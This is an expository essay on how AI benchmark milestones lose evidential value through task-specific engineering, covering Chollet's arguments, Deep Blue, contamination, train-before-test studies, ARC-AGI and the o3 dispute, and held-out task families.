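# Designing AI milestones that bar task-specific engineering

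## What an AI milestone is evidence of, and how targeting weakens it

An AI milestone is an achievement, such as a test score, a game won or a prize claimed, that people agree in advance to treat as evidence of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached a famous one in 1997, when it beat the reigning world champion and won its builders the Fredkin prize. Most milestones today are scores on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions, games or problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers train a system on a set of examples called the training set. The benchmark supplies a separate test set, with known right answers for scoring.

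A milestone is useful only to the extent that reaching it indicates wider ability. Few people need a machine that wins at chess, and those who watched the 1997 match wanted to know what else such a machine could do. Developers can break this connection through task-specific engineering, which is work on code, training data, prompts or tools that raises the score on one test without a matching gain on other tasks. Attempts to prevent it range from keeping test questions secret to writing detailed terms for bets. To judge these attempts, we need to know why passing a test counts as evidence of anything beyond the test.

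### The inference from people to machines

A person who plays chess at a high level is almost certainly intelligent in a broader sense. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it through a general ability that would also have let them learn many other skills. People who set AI milestones apply this reasoning to machines, inferring that a machine has the general ability if it can do a task that humans need that ability to do. Chollet objected that the inference holds only for something that acquires its skill the way people do.

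*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a similar point. Take a concept such as the haiku, and let X be the set of all strings relevant to it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each string in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the error. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h, and who answers all of them correctly, must hold f\*. A good exam contains a keystone set, which is why an examiner can ask twenty questions and draw conclusions about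 how someone would answer thousands.

A model has its own set of possible interpretations, F_l, and the exam remains valid for it if F_l = F_h, or at least if every misreading open to the model is also one that people make. Otherwise a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still hold an interpretation other than f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, which defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but, after a correct definition, failed to produce a valid example about 40% of the time. The models and the rates are out of date, but the condition on F_l and F_h does not depend on them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a related argument from psychology, that designers calibrate a human test on a defined human population and the test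 can be invalid outside it.

### Chess, from Newell to Deep Blue

Chess is the standard example of the inference going wrong. Chollet cites Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer science pioneer, who listed what chess involves: reasoning and search, complex perception and memory, planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. In Chollet's account, researchers assumed that building a champion program would require building these general abilities. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, they found that they had learned how to build a chess machine, and that little of this knowledge applied beyond similar board games.

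Newell's own text is more careful than that summary. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on the papers of a psychology symposium and complained that many excellent small experiments were not adding up to a theory of the mind. He suggested that psychologists study one complex human activity completely, and offered chess as a candidate. He added that another activity would do as well, since "no task is universal". This was a plan for studying people, and Newell did not claim that a machine that won at chess would need human abilities. He told experimenters always to find out what method a subject is using, because the same person can do the same task by radically different methods.

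Chollet also claims, without a source, that "many" in the 1970s believed chess required the entire scope of rational thought. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought otherwise. He wrote that chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", in a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page. In any case, Newell is the wrong person to blame for the inference.

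Deep Blue relied on hardware built for chess and on chess knowledge that people already had and gave to the machine. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes 480 purpose-built chips, with which the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. The chips rated positions by about 8,000 features, and the team created and tuned the large majority of these by hand. One rule gave a rook stuck behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn about half the credit of a rook on an unblocked file. The builders judged that rule critically important in the second game of the match. After an earlier version of the machine lost to Kasparov in 1996, they added features to fix specific problems from those games. Grandmasters wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and where the book ran out, a database of 700,000 games biased the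 machine towards accepted moves.

When a machine passes a test of this kind, some critics reply that the feat never required thinking, and others accuse those critics of moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck calls this pattern the "AI effect". Chollet sides with the critics. He argues that the intelligence behind the chess program belonged to the researchers, and that the program is only what they produced. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks. The chess example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Deep Blue shows that a program built only for chess could succeed at chess. How much evidence of intelligence a pass on another task provides depends on how likely it is that a program built only for that task could pass.

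The objection also doesn't apply to anyone who wants only the performance. If the goal is a chess machine, then chess strength is the right measure, as Chollet grants. Disputes over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived can depend on whether it is defined by performance or by skill acquisition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, including ones based on skill acquisition. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. The exercise had a single scorer, so it illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it.

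### What a pass is worth once developers aim at it

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a system has some general ability, and the evidence is that it passes a test. As an invented example, if a system with the ability passes 90% of the time and a system without it passes 3% of the time, the ratio is 0.90/0.03 = 30. An observer who first gave the hypothesis a 10% chance should raise that to about 77% after seeing the system pass.

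Suppose developers now target the test, so that systems without the ability pass 60% of the time, while systems with it still pass 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, and the same observer should move from 10% to about 14%. The score is the same in both cases, and the system may be too, but a narrow system could have produced that score more easily in the second case. Targeting therefore weakens the evidence even from developers who did none of it, because an observer has to weigh their result against the 60% unless the developers can show how they got it.

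### Two ways to buy a score

Chollet argues that developers can achieve a high score by building in prior knowledge or by using training data, and that an unlimited amount of either is enough. Deep Blue relied mostly on prior knowledge. A simpler example is a chatbot for which an engineer has written an answer to every expected question. Nobody would credit that program with understanding or expect it to handle a question the engineer had not thought of.

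Training data can do the same job without expert rules. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores many situations from, say, a video game, each paired with a suitable action. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored situation, its nearest neighbour, and returns the paired action. This is learning of a sort, because the program can handle situations that are not in the table if they are close enough to one that is. How close they must be depends on the similarity measure, which the programmer fixed at the start and which more data does not improve. But with enough entries, every situation in the game is close to a stored one, so the program plays well throughout that game, though it would be useless at a different one.

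The number of entries needed limits the method. If three quantities describe a situation and each needs a hundred steps, a million entries cover the game; with six quantities, it takes a trillion. So the method suits tests for which developers can easily generate large amounts of data, especially games and puzzles that run on a computer. For driving, by contrast, Chollet cites work that found 30 million training situations too few for a network to learn by plain supervised training. His example of success through large amounts of training data is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, though in a restricted version with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

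In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time were conceptually similar to such a lookup table. That is no longer a fair description of the best systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, credits current reasoning models with some capacity to adapt to tasks further from their training data. The paper presents the latest in a series of tests meant to resist both of these ways to raise a score. The lookup table is still a useful limiting case because it can pass a demanding test with almost no ability to generalize.

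### New to the system, or new to its developers

A system generalizes when it handles situations that differ from earlier ones, but a situation can be new to the system and familiar to its developers. Chollet therefore defines system-centric generalization as success on situations the system has not met before, and developer-aware generalization as success on situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The second definition in effect treats the developers as part of the system. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling the animals apart. The program has processed no photographs, so even the original thousand are new to it. But the engineer used those photographs to write the rules, so only other photographs can test for developer-aware generalization.

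Standard machine learning practice tests only for system-centric generalization. A separate test set ensures that the system has not seen the items, but the people who chose the system's design and training data may know what kind of item to expect. Adding more kinds of task to the benchmark does not solve this problem. Chollet criticizes several benchmarks of the 2010s that combined many kinds of task, because developers knew all the kinds in advance and could prepare for each. New video game levels have the same problem if the program that generates them is public, since developers can run it and train on as many levels as they like.

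The most obvious failure is contamination, where a model's training data includes test data or close copies of it. Passing a contaminated test is not even evidence of system-centric generalization. In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a system has learned the particulars of its training examples instead of something that carries over to new ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the term more broadly, to cover what developers know as well as what the system has stored. Its current test is made up of small puzzle games, which it calls environments, and it defines task-specific overfitting as preparing a system with knowledge of the same environments on which it is then scored. This includes training on those games or using a harness written by someone who knows them. A harness is the software around a model during a test: its instructions, tools, memory handling and the loop that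 calls it. To demonstrate this kind of overfitting, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players.

Domain-specific overfitting is preparing a system for a test's general type, for example by training it on many lookalike games or by writing strategies for such games into the harness. It can happen without any test item leaking. The foundation's experiment seems to show this. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one on a variant of the game TR87, but 0.0% either way on another game, BP35. TR87 is not among the three games that the foundation names as the researchers' targets. If that account is complete, the gain carried over to one unseen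 game of the same format but not to another. The foundation, however, takes the results as clear evidence that gains from a harness do not carry over to unseen games.

### Four hard cases

Task-specific engineering is anything developers do that raises a score without matching gains on other tasks, whether or not they intended that result or broke a rule.

The first case is an engineer who studies one type of IQ question, works out the solution and writes it as a program. Evans did roughly this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, which solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Such a program generalizes in the system-centric sense, because it can answer questions it has never processed, but not in the developer-aware sense, because the engineer knew the form of the questions beforehand. Chollet holds that the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's. The definition leads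 to the same conclusion, since the score on one question type rises sharply and nothing else improves. A longer test would not change this. Newell mentioned the idea of a single program that would take a whole standard intelligence test, but developers who know the test can build that program as a bundle of separate solvers like ANALOGY.

A student who practises on past papers is a less obvious case. Practice teaches some of the subject as well as exam technique, which is of little use elsewhere. Even this much practice is too much for an intelligence test, whose designers assume that people do not practise, but it is normal for a school exam. A student has time for a limited number of papers, and one who then does well on a new paper has usually understood the material, for the reason the keystone argument gives.

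Tolerating practice on past papers makes less sense for a model that has trained on all of them than for a student. If the model scored 95% on a sample of questions and next year's come from the same distribution, it should score about 95% again, as Mancoridis and colleagues note, but this guarantee covers only exam questions. The model has practised so much more than the student that the same mark supports different conclusions about each.

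In the next case, a laboratory trains a model on thousands of puzzles that resemble a benchmark's puzzles. None is a copy, so there is no contamination, but this is by definition domain-specific overfitting. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple recipe: ask a model to generate new puzzles of the type, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat. This can produce millions of puzzles, and at that scale most test items are close to something in the training data, much as in the lookup table. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the foundation's 2025 competition with a small model that scored 24%, using synthetic puzzles and further training during the test itself. That method is legitimate in an open contest, but the result is evidence about the method and only weak evidence about what else the model can do.

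The foundation believes that large commercial models have also received dense training on its earlier puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. This is good evidence that the model's training data contained material about the benchmark. It does not establish that anyone generated lookalike puzzles, or how much of the score depended on them. Whether such training is task-specific engineering also depends on what else it improved. Practice on abstract puzzles might make a model somewhat better at finding patterns in other material, and to that extent the gain would be general.

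Lastly, a bad test score may lead a laboratory to look for a weakness, and fixing it may improve the model at nearly everything. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, shows how far a remedy can spread. *ARC-AGI-3* traces it from a harness that outside researchers put around OpenAI's GPT-3 to a built-in feature of OpenAI's later model o1. An improvement that broad is not task-specific engineering, whatever prompted it. Still, a high score on the original test is slightly weaker evidence than a high score on a test the developers had never seen, because they had the original in view while they worked. The 1997 version of Deep Blue also began with a bad result and a search for its causes, but the remedies were new chess features and faster chess chips, which helped only with chess.

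So the cases differ in how far the gain spreads, which is a matter of degree. A change that adds 30 points on the target test and 28 on a range of other tasks is general, and one that adds 30 and 1 is task-specific. One that adds 30 and 12 is partly each, and no definition sets a cutoff between the two. The result also depends on which other tasks are chosen. Deep Blue's search methods are narrow compared with the whole of human thought but fairly general compared with other board games, so whoever sets a milestone has to name the wider ability it stands for before anyone can judge whether a gain on the test came with a similar gain in that ability. Even honest work becomes more task-specific when a test is repeated, because a laboratory that runs the same test every month and keeps whatever raised the score will end up keeping some changes that help only on that test.

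Placing a system on this scale requires comparing its performance before and after the work in question, on tasks other than the test. If the model is closed, meaning that its developer does not publish its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data or training methods, usually only the developer can make this comparison. Outsiders see the model's score on the test and perhaps on other public benchmarks, which the developer may also have targeted.

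## No prior training on the test

The most familiar way to protect a milestone is to bar developers from training a system on the test beforehand. Almost everyone accepts this rule in principle but disagrees about what "the test" covers. It can mean only the actual questions, those questions and any made to resemble them, or all problems of that kind and the test's format. Under the narrowest definition, a developer could train a system heavily on similar questions without breaking the rule.

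### What each reading bars

An item ban forbids only training on the test data, so it targets contamination. It puts little burden on honest developers, since no product depends on having learned a benchmark's particular questions. They can still break it by accident, because they gather training text from the web in bulk and many benchmarks are on the web. The ban is also easy to get around. A developer could take an arithmetic question about trains, change the trains to buses, alter the numbers, and train on the result without breaking the ban.

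A lookalike ban also forbids paraphrases of the test items and new items generated to resemble them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, worried about this kind of training when it replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard in 2024. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) quotes its complaint that some newer models had possibly trained on benchmark data "or on data very similar to benchmark data". But school arithmetic problems all resemble one another, so a developer who generates half a million of them to teach a model arithmetic will produce many that look like a benchmark's, even if nobody had the benchmark in mind. A lookalike ban therefore needs a similarity threshold, and any threshold will catch some ordinary teaching material.

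A task ban goes further and forbids training on the test task, meaning the kind of problem and the format. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some now add instruction data, which pairs sample requests with good responses, or rewrite part of the text as questions and answers, and the ban covers both of these common practices. It arguably covers less direct methods too. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data through repeated trials scored on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to find more like them, and keeps the top tenth of the text. Developers who use such methods choose documents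 with the benchmark in mind, even if none of the documents is a test item or closely resembles one.

Taken literally, a task ban would exclude nearly every current model, because models train on web text, which is full of quizzes and worked sums. It would also forbid teaching a model to answer questions, which is most of what its users want from it. It can also make a test less accurate, because a model that has rarely seen multiple-choice questions may know an answer and still fail to pick the right letter. The likelihood ratio depends on how often both narrow systems and systems with the ability pass, and a task ban makes the first less likely to pass but may also make the second less likely to.

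### What practice on the task is worth

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and set out to measure its effect. They used 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet tuned into chatbots, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, which tests world knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems.

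They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices around then. Newer models might score higher just because their developers used more computing power, so the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c_e is the point on the log scale at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

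Next they fine-tuned every model, continuing its training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems from two public collections for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training, and many of them rose from chance level to well above it. To check whether their settings had favoured the older models, the researchers gave only the newer ones the best of five learning rates on MMLU, and the difference was still about half a point.

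This result fits the explanation that newer models had already trained on task data, but it doesn't show that such training can produce a lead of that size. To test this, the researchers took only older models, fine-tuned one group on the task data and left the other unchanged. The fine-tuned group led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' actual lead over older ones. When both groups then received further training on the task data, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

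A third experiment changed the format of the test. It used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions. (This ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles or the ARC Prize Foundation.) Researchers usually score both in "cloze" form. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options, and count the most probable answer as its choice. In that form, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions that had served as practice for MMLU cut these leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Switching MMLU to cloze form cut the newer models' lead in this comparison from 6.8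 points to 0.8.

So the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge. Contamination could also explain the MMLU result on its own, because a model could have memorized questions with their answer letters, which don't help in cloze form. But contamination is a less natural explanation for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions.

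A ban on training on the test questions would have done little about this. Hugging Face chose the benchmarks for its revised leaderboard partly because it believed that models had not yet trained on them. One of them, GPQA, restricts access to its questions. Newer models still outscored older ones on it by 1.4 points at equal computation, and practice on multiple-choice questions reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

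The adjustment worked less well elsewhere. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it cut the lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark only from 1.6 to 1.3. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. The researchers suspected that their practice questions didn't match the test closely enough, since MMLU Pro offers ten options per question and most of the practice questions offered four. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant, which supports their suspicion. For MATH, they only conjecture a similar mismatch in how the problems are typeset, and part of the lead there may have been real progress.

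The researchers acknowledge a further gap in the argument. Nobody outside the companies can observe how much a model trained on the test task, so they infer it from how little the model gains from further training on it. This inference requires that practice stops helping beyond some amount, and that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing similar data in during pretraining. The evidence for both is reasonable. For example, a classifier given only computation and accuracy did barely better than chance at telling newer models from fine-tuned older ones. But all 56 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect in today's systems is unknown.

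### The same practice for everyone

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning each model on the same task data, in sufficient quantity, before scoring it, because they assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not forbid such training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

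Giving models equal practice on a test task before comparing them can erase apparent differences. Without it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training text probably contained little of it. After equal practice, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate, and none was ahead.

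Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, 1,464 times in all, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on average about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

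Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that heavy fine-tuning creates the agreement by making models alike. Ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave an order close to the one found afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For models already tuned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51, as one would expect if that tuning had included different amounts of benchmark practice.

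Giving models equal practice requires practice material, which many benchmarks no longer supply. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples and found that its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. They propose a method that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model practises first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. In this second stage, attempts that match the model's most common answer earn the reward.

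Wang and Heckel applied this to a Qwen math model and to versions of it that various teams had tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had the same practice, the average lead nearly vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage, so some of the remaining gains may be real gains in reasoning.

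A strict item ban would forbid this method, since it trains on the test questions. To check whether the models were merely learning those questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on a random half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same. Training on questions without answers seems to teach the task in general, which makes it harmless for Wang and Heckel's purpose but also means that a developer could gain from it without an answer key.

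### Equal practice and an absolute bar

These methods compare models with one another, but a milestone usually concerns one system and a fixed threshold, such as 90% on a named benchmark. Equal practice helps much less there, because it corrects a comparison by raising the scores of models that had not practised, without lowering the scores of those that had. A company that reached 90% by targeting the benchmark would keep that score.

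The bar could instead apply to the score after a standard course of practice, which would be a coherent milestone but would measure something else. Zhang and colleagues measure what a model can achieve once someone has adapted it to a task, which they call its potential. They say that this complements direct testing and should not replace it. Potential is the right quantity for a buyer who intends to adapt a model anyway. But a milestone can't show that a system copes with unfamiliar problems if the organizer first makes those problems familiar.

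The experiments are still useful for choosing a bar. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a system without the general ability would pass, which is normally a guess. An organizer can replace part of that guess with evidence by training weak open models hard on the task and seeing how far they get. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in effect did this when they raised older models' scores on GSM8K by 22 points. They also found that models normally began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² computing operations, but did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ after practice on 64,000 examples. With that practice, a model that used less than a tenth of the computation could have reached a milestone defined as the first score above chance. Such a trial gives only a lower limit on what targeting can achieve, because a large company can spend far more on targeting than an organizer can spend on simulating it.

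The milestone could instead be a comparison, for example a lead of 20 points over a named older model after both are fine-tuned in the same way for the test. This would remove much of the reward for targeting the test. But it would require access to the new system's weights, or a service that lets outsiders adjust them, and some companies do not readily allow this. Zhang and colleagues say that the problem then lies with the provider. That may be fair, but the organizer still couldn't test some of the systems that people most want to know about. Wang and Heckel's method doesn't help, since it also changes the weights. A company could do the fine-tuning itself and report the result, but outsiders would have to trust its account.

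An evaluator can give a closed model some practice by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, but this is too little to make up for differences in prior training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each model five examples in the prompt on MMLU and GSM8K, and the newer models still had their large leads.

### Generating lookalikes in a loop

In the experiments above, people had to collect or write the practice material. A model that can reason through problems can now produce its own, which makes the lookalike ban much more important. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this method can target the foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in those benchmarks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

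The model writes and solves new puzzles, then trains on the reasoning that passes an automatic check. The improved model repeats the process, and no person has to write or mark anything. Checking is comparatively easy for these puzzles because a proposed rule must be wrong if it fails to reproduce the example pairs.

The model learns reasoning steps that suit the format this way, without necessarily learning the answer to any test puzzle. The designers of ARC-AGI-1 gave every puzzle a different rule so that nobody could prepare and a solver would have to work out something new during the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, dense enough practice reduces that need and can remove it, provided the private test puzzles are similar to the public ones from which the loop starts. A developer can do all of this without breaking an item ban, because no test item enters the training data.

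A ban on lookalikes would forbid the loop of generating problems, checking solutions and training on the successes, but that loop is also useful elsewhere. The foundation says that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, with programming as its main example. The loop is a natural way to improve a model in such a field. If the test consists of abstract grid puzzles, the ban would prevent almost no useful training, because few people need grid puzzles solved. But a ban for a programming or mathematics test would forbid some of the training that makes a model good at those subjects.

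It is also unclear how much the loop has contributed to real scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also claim in *ARC Prize 2025* that models have overfitted to the first two benchmarks, again citing Gemini 3's use of the colour code, but they concede that they cannot quantify the effect.

### OpenAI's o3 and the public training set

The best-known dispute over prior training involved far fewer puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a breakthrough and compared it with the scores of earlier OpenAI models, which had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The post also labelled the model "tuned". OpenAI had told the organizers that it trained this version of o3 on 75%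 of the public training set, which would be 300 of 400 puzzles, but had shared no further details. The organizers had not tested a version without that training.

There is a strong case that this was fair under the rules. The benchmark came with a training set, which Chollet and colleagues describe as a way to show the format and let test-takers learn the basic concepts that the puzzles assume, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Since each puzzle has its own rule, a memorized solution to one of the 300 would not solve a test puzzle. OpenAI staff also said publicly that these puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data, and that they had done no extra fine-tuning for the benchmark.

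Critics mainly objected to charting o3's score, obtained after practice, alongside the scores of general models that had no known preparation of this kind. ARC-AGI-1 can measure how well a system does after studying the training set, which is how contest entrants used it, or how well a general-purpose model handles puzzles it was never prepared for. The post's claim that o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" depends on the second use, but o3 took the test after studying the training set.

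Purpose-built programs make this objection more serious. ARC Prize reported in the same post that a large ensemble of contest entries could score 81% on the benchmark's private set, and that simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. Nobody considered those programs general reasoners. Since narrow systems could score around 80%, the value of such a score as evidence depended on how the system had obtained it. Practice on three hundred varied puzzles seems unlikely to account for most of a rise from 5% to 75.7%. But without a test of a version of o3 that had not trained on those puzzles, the share due to practice is unknown.

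According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said that the model it released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC-AGI, though some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles were public. This version also ran with less computation, could process images and had additional tuning for use in products, so a difference between its score and the earlier version's could have causes other than the training. The same report says the earlier version trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, read literally, could include evaluation puzzles as well as training ones. This is probably a loose paraphrase of the original disclosure, but the difference matters if a milestone bans training on test items.

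The foundation has since moved from an item ban to something close to a task ban. For ARC-AGI-2 it published roughly ten puzzles for each one it kept private. For ARC-AGI-3 it published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it now describes the public games as a demonstration rather than training material. Its official leaderboard is for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, like a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about it. The foundation promises to discount gains from direct targeting, but only "to the extent possible". It knew about o3's 300 puzzles because OpenAI disclosed them, and a company that trained a closed model on thousands of similar games could choose not to disclose it.

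## Held-out task families

A ban on task-specific training works only if developers obey it or somebody can catch those who don't. An organizer who can't rely on either may instead score systems on a held-out task family, a whole kind of task kept secret until the test. Developers can't train for a kind of task they don't know about, so nobody needs to inspect their training data.

Most secret test sets offer less protection than held-out task families, because they contain new items of a known kind. Suppose an organizer publishes 100 sliding-block puzzles and keeps another 50 secret. An engineer can study the 100, write a solver and do well on the 50 without seeing them. If the secret puzzles were of a kind the engineer had never seen, that solver would be useless, and a system would have to work out the new kind itself to do well.

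Whether a test is new to developers therefore depends on whether we count items or kinds of task. The fresh photographs in the earlier example were new only as items, because the engineer expected more cats and dogs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as a system that can adapt to problems its developers "did not anticipate". An organizer needs a new kind of task to test developer-aware generalization across tasks.

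### Early competitions with hidden levels and games

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem early, because they commonly trained and scored a program in the same simulated environment. Whiteson and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, warned that such programs could overfit to their environment and earn misleadingly high scores. They proposed scoring each program on several environments drawn from a distribution. This makes one environment's quirks harder to exploit, but a designer who knows the distribution can still prepare the program for it.

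In OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest, entrants trained programs on existing levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and OpenAI scored the programs on secret levels made for the contest. Chollet argues that unseen levels of a known game measure only what he calls local generalization, the ability to handle new cases within a single task or a well-defined set of tasks. Every entrant knew that Sonic mostly runs to the right and jumps over obstacles, and could design a program around that.

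The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, held out whole games. Its organizers wrote many small games in one description language, published some of them and scored entries on others. In the main track, they also gave each program a simulator of the game it was playing, and the successful entries mostly used it to try out sequences of moves before acting. Success on the hidden games therefore came from a general method, but one that depends on an accurate simulator.

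The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 adapted its hidden tests from experiments on animals, such as tests of whether an animal remembers where food went after it disappears from sight. Entrants did not have the tests, but they could practise in the same simulated arena with the same walls, ramps and food. The tests put these familiar objects in new arrangements, so it is hard to say whether they belonged to a new task family.

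### A secret set in a known format

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 share a format that developers could prepare for, even though each puzzle has its own rule and so resembles a tiny task family. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it used brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations. Such operations might include rotating a grid or recolouring an object. The program tries combinations of them until one turns the first grid of every example pair into the second, then applies that combination to the test grid. With 100 operations, there are 1,010,100 sequences of up to three, which a computer can check quickly.

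People who had studied the public puzzles chose operations that were likely to be useful on the private ones, so this worked without any private puzzle leaking. The organizers later judged that brute force could solve 49% of the private puzzles, because at least one entry in 2020 had solved each of those. No single entry came close to 49%, but the figure shows that secrecy gave little protection to about half the set.

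Learning systems have since gone further in the same format. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Cognizant reported the result itself and used the public evaluation puzzles, so the 76% isn't directly comparable with o3's 75.7% on unpublished ones. A model trained only on these puzzles can hardly have much ability beyond them.

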